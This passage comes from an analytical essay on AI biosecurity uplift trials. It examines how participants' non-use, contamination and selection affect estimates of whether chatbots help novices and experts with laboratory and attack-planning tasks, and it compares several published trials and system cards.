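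To be in the per-protocol set, a participant needed at least one recorded interaction with the study's tools or training, and had to either attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finish all five tasks early. A chatbot query, a web search or attendance at a training event all counted as interactions. Someone in the AI arm who came every day, searched the web and never opened a chatbot would have qualified, so the last two rows do not show results with all the people who hadn't used the AI removed. An independent committee decided who belonged in the set, using attendance logs and the times at which they completed tasks.

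The difference between the arms rose from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points in the per-protocol analysis because the arms got smaller while the AI arm's lead stayed at 11 successes. The analysis left out 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, including two from each arm who had succeeded at growing cells. Successes therefore fell from 53 to 51 in the AI arm and from 42 to 40 in the control arm.

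This comparison is still fairer than dropping non-users from the AI arm alone. Both arms had sessions to attend, so the researchers could apply the same attendance rule to each, much as the Coronary Drug Project could compare people who took their pills regularly in both of its groups. The result could be biased if access to a chatbot changed who kept coming, for example by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up. There is weak evidence against this: the numbers excluded from each arm were nearly equal, and the remaining participants were similar in age, biology experience and attitudes to AI.

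The P value of 0.025 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The researchers tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes and did not adjust for the number of tests, reasoning that each task reflects a different skill. The simplest adjustment would require a P value below 0.0125. But other results also suggest a benefit. The AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. A real benefit on this task is plausible, but the per-protocol analysis doesn't show whether it was larger among people who used the AI more.

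### How much the AI arm used the chatbots

Only two of the 77 people in the AI arm never opened the chatbots, and both withdrew within 48 hours. The other 75 all had at least some logged use, so take-up was 97% by the loosest definition, which counts any use.

Participants in the chatbot arm averaged 23 prompts a day. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which suggests about 850 prompts per person over the trial. Total use ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens, and a few of the 75 people in the arm probably barely used the chatbots. But the arm as a whole seems to have relied on them, since it used them more than any single website and ran fewer web searches than the control arm.

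Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. This matters because a chatbot may give better advice when it has a photograph of a failing experiment than when it has only a novice's description. However, according to the appendix, the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the data from Anthropic's Claude did not include uploaded files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the tokens, so some of the 40% may have uploaded images to Claude.

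Even an accurate count of people who uploaded no images would not measure non-use of the models, because someone can type hundreds of questions without uploading a picture. In the post for METR, Righetti also cautions that more data would be needed to know whether uploading images helps. The 40% figure shows that many people left one feature unused. Dividing the trial's results by 0.6, as if only 60% of participants had used the models, would be a mistake.

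Between week two and week eight, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those in the control arm became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Disappointment after regular use would explain the AI arm's shift better than underuse would, because people who had hardly tried the chatbots would have had little reason to change their minds.

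### Did heavier users do better?

Hong and colleagues found no clear link between chatbot use and success at growing cells. If heavier use made no difference, that would count against underuse as an explanation for the result, because encouraging people to use the chatbots more would presumably not have helped. But the estimate is too imprecise to establish that heavier use made no difference, and selection could also distort it.

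The odds ratio of 1.39 is for an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in average tokens per session. About 69% of the AI arm succeeded at growing cells. If an average user had that chance, the odds ratio implies about 75% for someone one standard deviation above the average and 61% for someone one standard deviation below. This 14-point gap is as large as the difference between the two arms.

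The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73. In the same comparison between a heavy and a light user, the heavy user's odds of success could be anywhere from half to more than seven times the light user's. The data are therefore compatible with heavy use greatly reducing the odds of success, having no effect or greatly increasing them.

The researchers ran this analysis only for the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. So it provides no evidence on whether heavier users did better at assembling DNA or producing the virus, the two tasks that stopped most people from completing the core sequence.

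### An illustrative correction for non-use

No one knows how many people in the AI arm used the chatbots too little to benefit, but we can calculate how much different numbers would matter. Suppose 10% of the arm were effective non-users, who got the same results as they would have without a chatbot. Suppose also that the four control participants who admitted to using AI got the same kind of help as the AI arm. Take-up would then be 90% in the AI arm and 5.3% in the control arm, a difference of 84.7 percentage points.

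Dividing by 0.847 changes the effect on growing cells from 13.6 to 16.0 points and the effect on the core sequence from −1.4 to −1.6 points. These figures are illustrations, not findings of the trial, because the 10% is invented. The table adds two other cases. In the milder one, only the two people who left at once were non-users. In the more pessimistic one, a quarter of the AI arm were effective non-users and all seven control participants who gave no answer had used AI.

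| Assumed take-up, AI arm | Assumed take-up, control arm | Growing cells, points (95% interval) | Core sequence, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| 97.4% | 5.3% | 14.7 (−2.0 to 30.5) | −1.5 (−10.7 to 7.5) |
| 90% | 5.3% | 16.0 (−2.1 to 33.2) | −1.6 (−11.7 to 8.1) |
| 75% | 14.5% | 22.4 (−3.0 to 46.4) | −2.3 (−16.4 to 11.4) |

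The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the assumed take-up as known. They also rely on the exclusion restriction, which has some support here. Both arms took the same course beforehand and reported similar effort and frustration throughout the trial, so there is no obvious sign that assignment alone raised morale in one arm or lowered it in the other.

The estimate for the core sequence is negative in every row, so correcting for ordinary non-use cannot make it an estimated benefit. Non-use may well have shrunk the effect on growing cells. If non-use was about 10%, it shrank the effect by a couple of points, which is small compared with an interval 30 points wide.

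The upper limits provide another check. Hong and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 21.6-point increase in completion of the core sequence, but the uncorrected upper limit is 6.9 points. An effect of 21.6 points among compliers would therefore require a difference in take-up below about 32 percentage points (6.9 / 21.6), and the 15-point increase that forecasters expected would require a difference below 46 points. Either figure would mean that more than half of the AI arm got nothing from the chatbots, despite an average of 23 prompts a day.

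That could still be true if most people used the chatbots badly, but an IV estimate does not correct for unskilled use. An analyst could relabel unskilled users as non-users only by assuming that the chatbots had no effect on them. That assumption is risky if some of the advice was wrong, because a participant who follows bad advice may do worse than one who never asked. Assignment would then have lowered the success of people labelled as non-users, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

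### What the low completion rates leave open

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the control arm's.

Even if everyone in the AI arm had used the chatbots fully, these results would not have ruled out a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, mainly because there were so few successes. Non-use made this problem only slightly worse.

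With the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, a trial in which everyone used the AI as assigned would need about 250 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. If 10% of the AI arm didn't use it, the trial would need about 300 per arm. Full use would have reduced the required sample by about 50 people per arm, but the actual arms were each more than 170 people short of 250.

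Which effects the trial excluded also depends on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. The forecasters expected AI to raise completions from 12 to 27 per 100 people. That difference of 15 is well above the uncorrected upper limit, but the ratio of 2.25 is inside the 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in both arms, but the data cannot show whether they also overestimated how much AI multiplies the chance of success.

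Hong and colleagues fitted a pooled model after seeing the results. For the core sequence, it gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and a 78% probability of some benefit. This estimate is more favourable than the raw count of four against five because the model draws on the AI arm's better results on other tasks. The interval includes a doubling, but the estimate deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis.

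The researchers also divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of participants reached the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that participants benefited from the chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with most of them having ignored the tool.

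The DNA task also limited how much AI help could affect the main result. Twelve people in the AI arm (15.6%) and 14 in the control arm (18.4%) succeeded at it. Anyone who failed it could not complete the core sequence, however well they grew cells. The AI arm's 11 extra successes at growing cells were therefore unlikely to lead to more completions.

When planning the trial, the researchers expected AI to help more with assembling DNA than with growing cells. They assumed it would raise the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5% for assembling DNA, but only from 53% to 58% for growing cells. The gain on growing cells was larger than they assumed, while the expected 27-point gain on assembling DNA did not appear. General underuse of the chatbots would not explain why AI failed to help with the task where they expected the larger gain.

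### Wrong advice as a rival explanation

Novices may have failed to assemble DNA because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from working in a laboratory. Without it, they might have been unable to carry out even perfect instructions from a chatbot. In November 2026, a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this explanation by reviewing participants' chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models often gave wrong advice before participants reached the hands-on part of the task.

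The team focused on a step that required no laboratory skill. Participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable way to combine them. A chatbot with enough information should be good at this, and the notebooks recorded what each person chose.

In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials for the task, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested incorrect materials along with the correct ones. They recoded participants by what each had used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials, and another four had used the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

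The reanalysis makes tacit knowledge look less important, but 41% probably overestimates how often novices can do the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper estimate because those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able, which is the selection problem that affects per-protocol analyses.

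Using the last attempt creates a further bias. Anyone who succeeded had, by definition, used the right materials, but someone who started with the right materials, failed because of poor technique and then tried others would count as having chosen wrongly. The recoding would misclassify that hands-on failure as a wrong choice of materials and inflate the success rate among the remaining people.

Correct advice could have produced an uplift of roughly 5 to 14 percentage points on this task without any increase in chatbot use. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes out of 77, or 32%, against 18% in the control arm. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had instead chosen correctly but succeeded only half as often as the other 29, the AI arm's rate would have been about 24%. These estimates are rough because they leave the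 control arm's result unchanged and ignore chance.

The AI arm's mistakes do not by themselves explain why it did no better than the control arm. The explanation also depends on how often the control arm made similar mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, though by the same loose coding that the reanalysis criticizes. If control participants chose the wrong materials about as often after searching the web, the chatbots were no better than the web at this step. If control participants chose correctly more often, the chatbots made participants' choices worse. In either case, participants had used the AI and got little from it.

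Other evidence from the trial fits the view that hands-on skill was not the whole problem. More than half of the control arm succeeded at growing cells, which people often expect to depend on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard. The trial somewhat supports that warning, but the low success rates on the later tasks show that novices still found the work hard.

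Wrong advice and unskilled use are difficult to separate completely. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. An experienced user might have noticed that a chatbot lacked necessary information and supplied it, where a novice accepted the first answer, so more skilled use might have helped some participants. But these participants had already asked for help, and a rule requiring more prompts would not have taught them to recognize a wrong answer.

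Whether non-use or wrong advice explains the small benefit affects how the result applies to later models. If non-use hid a large benefit, the trial understated how much the mid-2025 models helped the people who used them, and researchers could correct its data for that. If the models gave wrong advice, the small benefit was real for those models and users, but it is a poor guide to models that give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and expect future trials could show greater uplift. Reanalyzing the 2025 data can't measure that uplift, because nobody in the trial had access to those models.

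## What other trials recorded about who used the AI

Hong and colleagues published enough about chatbot use to show that ordinary non-use could not have hidden a large gain on their core tasks. Few other misuse trials allow that check. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compare a study they ran for Amazon with ten others. Their table lists each study's sample, design, statistics, models and main finding, but has no column for how many people used the AI.

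This gap matters less when a trial finds a large gain, because non-use and contamination normally shrink the measured gain. When a trial finds little or no gain, readers need the take-up figures to tell whether the AI didn't help or participants didn't use it.

Two well-known early studies are of the second kind. In 2024, RAND reported a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). OpenAI's study that year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. RAND's design also makes it unclear who counts as a user, since one team member can use the chatbot on behalf of everyone else.

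### A large gain with no count of non-users

In the study of 57 novices by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, accuracy on eight sets of biology questions rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with chatbots. The headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4.

The study randomly assigned conditions only to the 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds, who typically did one coding task each. The other ten, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months and alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison. But participants picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet that also gave their starting condition, which is a weaker safeguard than random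 assignment. Anything they learned from a chatbot could also have helped them on the next task without one, which would narrow the gap between the two conditions.

The researchers' platform logged every query except those to Gemini Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, and participants uploaded those reports separately. But the published results do not give the share of AI-condition tasks on which nobody queried a model. They show how messages were divided among the models (Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5%) and that participants used Deep Research on 37.5% of tasks. The other 62.5% cannot be counted as non-use, because participants had several other chatbots and were told to use Deep Research sparingly.

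The closest thing to a measure of how many participants used the AI comes from their written comments, in which an AI annotator found signs that 93.5% of "LLM-assisted novices" had used a model for research. This cannot be a share of 57 or fewer people, because other percentages in the same column, such as 70.1%, match no whole number of people in a group that small. All the percentages in the column fit a total of 77, so the unit counted was probably one person's work on one question set.

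The annotator also seems to have made mistakes, so its codes are a poor substitute for the logs. It found an "LLM refusal" in 22% of control entries, close to the 25% in the AI condition, although control participants were not supposed to have an LLM. Some may have secretly used chatbots, but annotation errors seem likelier, because the annotator did not know which condition a comment came from and the researchers had asked control participants how an AI might have helped.

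The missing figure makes little difference to the main result, which is that chatbots helped novices a great deal with these questions. Zhang and colleagues compare the two conditions without correcting for non-use. If participants had ignored the chatbots on 10% of AI-condition tasks and secretly used one on 5% of control tasks, correcting for this would raise the 12-point gain to 12 / 0.85 = 14 points.

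The missing figure matters more for the one question set where the AI group did not score higher, a long virology exercise with about 15 participants. The control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which turned a literature search into a reading exercise. Participants who had the paper may also have asked the chatbots fewer questions. The first explanation implies that AI adds little once someone has the right paper, but the second does not. The platform's logs could help distinguish the two.

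### A planning study with a strict pass mark

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Their participants had limited relevant training, such as a college course in the subject but no completed degree. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker, and experts scored the plans without knowing whether a model had helped.

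The study had three groups. A control-only group planned for one day with a search engine. An AI-only group planned for one day with a pre-release model. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This allowed two comparisons:

- *Generative uplift* is the difference between plans written with the model from the start and all first-day plans written without it.
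- *Revisionist uplift* is the difference between the crossover group's second-day and first-day plans.

Under the written rule, a model gives "material uplift" if at least one score meets two conditions in both comparisons. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests, and it must be at least 10% of the score's range. Only the radiological domain met the standard. It is unclear how, because the results describe significant generative uplift there but do not mention revisionist uplift. If the revisionist comparison fell short, the finding does not follow from the rule.

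A rule this strict protects against false alarms, but it makes a real effect easier to miss when some participants don't use the model. Suppose the model improves its users' scores by 12% of the range and 20% of participants ignore it. The average improvement is then 0.8 × 12 = 9.6%, which fails the test however many people take part. Requiring two positive comparisons also makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. They share the crossover group's first-day plans, so they are not fully independent, but the chance of missing a real effect still rises.

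The revisionist comparison has the opposite weakness. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so the measured uplift includes any improvement that came from the extra day. A participant who ignored the model for four hours and only fixed the previous day's mistakes would appear to have received uplift. Dividing by take-up would make this error larger, because the extra day helps non-users too.

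### Who was assigned, and who was left out

Gupta and colleagues call their study a randomized controlled trial in a summary table, but their account of the method never describes assigning participants at random. They say they tried to balance the groups by prior experience with language models. This is sensible because experience probably affects how much people use a model, but it does not balance motivation or general ability. Without random assignment, neither a comparison of the groups nor an instrumental-variable estimate has its usual justification.

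It is also hard to tell who was excluded. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and recruitment and vetting produced "527 usable red teams". They do not define "usable", and elsewhere they describe the 527 as participants rather than teams. The group sizes in their results add up to 531. Staff excluded some people before the study, when they checked eligibility. Others could have been excluded afterwards, because facilitators checked each plan for completeness at the end of the session, and only plans that passed went on to a second check and then to the experts. The researchers do not report how many plans failed, if any.

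Excluding participants after the session could change the results. In the radiological domain, the AI-only group had 35 members, compared with 43 in the crossover group and 42 in the control-only group. The groups may have been unequal from the start. If the AI-only group had instead started with 43 people who averaged 20 out of 100, and the eight missing from the results had averaged 5, the remaining 35 would average 23.4. About a third of the 10-point pass mark would then have come from losing weak plans. Nothing shows that this happened. A count of how many people started in each group would show whether the AI-only group lost members.

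### Why 96 to 98% is a weak measure of use

Gupta and colleagues report that 96% to 97.8% of model-assisted plans, depending on the domain, involved at least one technical exchange with the model. This measure was meant to show whether the model gave any technical instruction, not to record take-up, although the figures make take-up look almost complete.

They counted a conversation if any single reply contained both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a technical word, such as "gram", so a cake recipe would qualify. The test also checks only the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether the participant understood them, believed them or used them in the plan. Someone who got one qualifying reply in the first ten minutes and then worked from search results for the rest of the day would count the same as someone who built the whole plan with the model.

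The figure means that at most about 4% of participants in any domain could have ignored the model completely. The study logged 27,766 prompts and responses, or about 79 for each of the 353 model-assisted plans, which suggests that many participants did much more than try the model once. But some may have used it very little, and the researchers do not show how use varied from person to person. The plans do not show this either, because facilitators removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" so that the experts would not know who had used the model.

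There is even less information about the control participants. They had a traditional search engine, and facilitators supervised groups of about 5 to 15 people, but Gupta and colleagues do not mention blocking outside chatbots or checking for their use. If control participants used them, this would have lowered generative uplift in all four domains, including the three in which the study found no material uplift.

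Data on how much participants used the model would be most valuable for the follow-up test. After the radiological finding, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The safeguards may have succeeded, either because the model refused requests for help or because its refusals led participants to use it less. But participants may have used it less for an unrelated reason, such as being a less motivated group of volunteers, which would not be a success for the safeguards. The published account gives neither the sample size nor the amount of use in the follow-up.

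### Trials with a dozen people or fewer in each arm

In a very small trial, one person's behaviour can change take-up a lot. The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to two groups of five. Both groups had the internet, and one also had ChatGPT. Participants tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein over three days, and anyone who failed got a second attempt. Four people with ChatGPT and three without it completed the steps. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three of the four with ChatGPT and two of the three without it.

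Observers watched the participants throughout and could have recorded who consulted ChatGPT and when, but the paper reports no measure of use. With five people per group, one non-user would lower take-up to 80% and raise the estimated effect from 20 to 25 percentage points. Chance matters far more than this correction, since one more success in the control group would have erased the difference.

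The staff also affected how people used the AI. When participants got stuck, an expert helped them continue, sometimes by helping to write another prompt. This probably reduced both non-use and unskilled use, but it meant the trial compared ChatGPT plus an expert with the internet plus an expert. The observers' notes are more informative than the success counts, and they include two problems that a log of only whether people used ChatGPT would not have shown. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly went back to text. In the main trial, participants who used the text version complained that its long answers slowed them down.

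In its 2025 trials of its own models, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the internet plus Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a summary of what AI developers had disclosed, each group had 8 to 10 contracted participants, the model had no safeguards, and Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

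Neither summary gives the number who used Claude, and in groups this small, a few people who didn't use it could noticeably change the average. Suppose the Opus 4 group had ten members, and three ignored the model and scored like the average control participant. The other seven would have averaged (10 × 2.53 − 3) / 7 = 3.2 times the control score. A developer that judged risk by this ratio could decide differently at 3.2 than at 2.5.

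The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) describes a trial with PhD-level biologists. Anthropic gave them up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures and found an average of 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. The card does not report whether assignment was random or how much participants used the models.

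Even so, one comparison in the card is weak evidence that most of the twelve biologists used the model. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 when Anthropic had it do the task five times without a human participant. If many of the biologists had ignored the model, their average would probably have been closer to the internet-only group's than to the model's own.

The second clue is that the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and no subgroup can have averaged that low. A few non-users could otherwise have hidden such an average among the users. If ten users averaged 1.5 failures and two non-users averaged 8, for example, the group's average would be 2.6. Given the actual best score, non-use could have hidden a notable result only if the people who ignored the model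 would have done better with it than everyone who used it.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group using Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had ten people, or to the earlier group using its model more. Usage logs would let readers check whether it did.

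In a second trial described in the same card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write a plan for a catastrophic scenario. The card describes no control group. Anthropic looked for any plan that graders judged both credible and substantially improved by the model, and found none. This standard depends on the best plan, so people who ignore the model don't dilute the result as they would an average, but each one still removes a chance of finding a dangerous plan. If three of the ten had ignored the model, the trial would have tested only seven people.

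By June 2026, Anthropic was more concerned about unskilled use. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and often repeated attempts, and that performance falls quickly when users steer the model badly. A count of who opened the chatbot would not show how skillfully they used it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later model's assessment, urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants. Larger trials would reduce the role of chance, but readers would not learn who used the model unless Anthropic also published that.

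### Better records from trials of ordinary work

The trial of office work by Cruces and colleagues has much better data on AI use than most misuse trials. The chatbot was built into the experiment's web page, so the researchers could report that 81% of less educated participants and 86% of more educated ones in the AI arm used it. In the control arm, they suspected 11% of less educated participants and 15% of more educated ones of using AI. These figures made it possible to rescale the main results to estimate the effect of using AI, as described earlier.

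The same rescaling can be applied to a follow-up quiz that everyone took without AI. Less educated participants who had been offered the chatbot scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Dividing by the 70-percentage-point difference in take-up gives about 0.24 standard deviations among compliers. So some of the benefit lasted after participants stopped using the chatbot, at least for questions about the same task. Such a carry-over would shrink the measured gain in a study that alternates conditions, as Zhang and colleagues' study did for its written questions.

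The chat logs also show that message counts can be a misleading measure of use. People who used the chatbot sent it only about three messages on average, yet 64% of their final answers included a full copy of AI-written text. A ten-message minimum would have classified most of these people as non-users, although the chatbot had written much of their work. A threshold that suits a laboratory trial, where people ask for help over several weeks, would be too high for a short writing task.

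The main weakness of this trial is missing data. The researchers randomly assigned 1,795 people but analysed only the 1,174 who finished. They describe their estimates as intention-to-treat, and they did analyse finishers in their assigned arms regardless of whether they used the AI, but a full intention-to-treat analysis would also include the people who dropped out. Completion rates were similar in the two arms (64% with AI and 66% without), and so were the recorded characteristics of those who finished. This is reassuring, though the people who dropped out could still have differed between the arms in ways the researchers didn't record.

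METR's trials of software developers had a selection problem that began before random assignment. In the 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. METR then began a larger study with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

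Those tasks never entered the experiment, so perfect compliance would not have solved the problem. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 40% on 30 tasks and by 10% on another 70. The average saving per task is 19%, but if the developer submits only the 70, the trial will find 10%, and nothing in the usage logs will look wrong. An uplift trial could lose people in the same way if keen chatbot users refuse to join because they might spend eight weeks in the control arm.

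### Task length, supervision and instructions

The trials vary in how long people worked, how closely staff watched them and what they were told about using AI.

| Trial | Working time | Supervision and instructions | Use in the AI arm | AI use in the control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | About 20 minutes | Online; use encouraged but optional | 84% used it on the task | 13% suspected |
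| Gupta and colleagues | One session of 4 or 6 hours with AI | Facilitator for every 5 to 15 people | 96–97.8% of plans had a technical exchange | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 13 hours per task | Logged platform; use encouraged | No share reported | None reported; use elsewhere not ruled out |
| Anthropic, virology protocol | Up to 16 hours | Not described | Not reported | Not reported |
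| Los Alamos pilot | About 3 days per attempt | Constant observation; expert help | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hong and colleagues | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Staffed laboratory; use optional | 97% used it at least once | 5.8% of those who answered admitted it |

Take-up was lowest in the shortest trial, where people worked online and unsupervised. This is partly because, when take-up means having ever used the AI, a longer trial gives people more chances to count as users. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of opening a chatbot on any given day. In a one-day trial, they will probably count as a non-user. Over 37 days, the chance that they open it at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁷, or 98%. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that longer tasks make people turn to AI. To compare a long trial with a short one, researchers would need the share of days or tasks on which people used the AI.

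The evidence on instructions is a little better, because one trial measured the same people's use with and without prompting. In the trial by Cruces and colleagues, chatbot use fell by 10 percentage points from the guided tutorial to the task itself, where using it was optional. Prompting people to try the tool seems to raise take-up, although some may have decided after the tutorial that they did not need it. None of these trials tested this directly by randomly varying the instructions.

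Supervision may also reduce contamination. The rate was 13% online and 5.8% in a laboratory with firewalls, but the online figure comes from covert monitoring and the laboratory figure from participants' own admissions, which probably miss some use. Pay differed too. The best answers in the online trial earned a gift card worth more than 15 hours at Argentina's minimum wage, which gave control participants a strong reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues' study paid a flat hourly rate, which removes that temptation but may also give people in the AI arm less reason to make full use of the model.

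## Whose use of AI should the estimate describe?

Participants might use the AI more or less if a trial changed their pay, supervision or instructions, but an attacker would face none of those conditions. Before choosing among the three estimates, a developer has to decide whose behaviour it wants to know about, and it can't settle that question with statistics.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

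Low take-up may be part of what the study should measure. Attackers, like volunteers, can distrust a chatbot, lose patience with it or ask it the wrong questions. They also have a reason to avoid it that volunteers lack, since developers watch for dangerous requests and act on them. If 40% of volunteers ignore a chatbot that researchers give them, it would be odd to assume every attacker would use it. Correcting for non-use would then remove a real limit on how much AI helps attackers, and the intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate would be the right one.

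The opposing argument is that volunteers are doing a temporary job, and many have little reason to care about the outcome. An attacker has chosen the goal and can spend months learning, try several models and start again after a failure. A trial's average may therefore understate how much the model would help the few people who would attempt an attack.

Righetti's post for METR lends some support to this second view. It suggests that trials may underestimate a model's real-world capabilities because participants learn slowly and because other developers may need months to build tools that make the model more useful. Righetti offers this as a hypothesis, says nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, and still reads the 2025 laboratory trial as evidence that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

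Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because novices will get better at using language models. But participants' work was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials, and did the steps as separate tasks. The extra obstacles an attacker faces would lower the chance of success, but they could raise or lower the uplift, because a chatbot might help with them too.

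Persistence does not always increase uplift either. Suppose attempts at a task are independent, and each succeeds 15% of the time without AI and 30% with it, as for compliers in the invented trial. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

| Number of attempts | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| 4 | 48% | 76% | 28 points |
| 20 | 96% | 99.9% | 4 points |

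Someone who tries four times gains more from the AI than the trial suggests, but someone who tries 20 times would almost certainly succeed without it. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their mistakes and some never acquire the skill. Still, a determined attacker's uplift could be well below the trial's estimate if persistence alone can solve the task. The AI mainly saves such an attacker time, which a success rate measured at a fixed deadline captures poorly.

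### Use today and use after people improve

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would perform if a company launched the model and people then became much better at using AI over the next few years. Safety decisions often depend on that later performance, but a trial measures current performance.

How much this matters depends on whether the developer can restrict the model after release. Righetti suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, and accepts that a developer might operate at somewhat higher risk for a few months between them if misuse is unlikely. That assumes the developer can tighten safeguards when a later trial finds more uplift. It can do so for a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. An estimate of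 present-day use is therefore more defensible for a model that stays on the developer's servers. If the weights will be downloadable, the developer needs to know how well people might use the model at any time while it remains worth using.

### Novices and experts

Most of the trials described so far recruited novices, and Gupta and colleagues did so by design. Some biosecurity writers think novices are the wrong group to study, because experts will benefit from a model first. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete a dangerous task with AI, people with partial expertise may have been using AI to get past their own obstacles for a year or more.

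Two past attacks give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The main counterargument is that untrained people far outnumber experts. Suppose there are 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same tiny share of each group wants to carry out an attack. There would then be 1,000 untrained attackers for every trained one. If AI raised the untrained attackers' chance of success by 1 percentage point, it would add ten successes, while helping the trained attacker could add at most one. Experts would matter more only if they were much more likely to attempt an attack, or if their attacks were far deadlier. Both are possible, especially for new kinds of weapon that no novice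 could design.

Expert uplift and novice uplift are therefore separate quantities, and a small estimate for one does not rule out a large value for the other. Righetti calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now, but expects them to be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at novel research is hard to define. Noncompliance could also be worse, since a specialist may see no need for a chatbot. As in the earlier example of skilled never-takers, a per-protocol analysis can then miss most of the uplift.

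### Compliers may not resemble attackers

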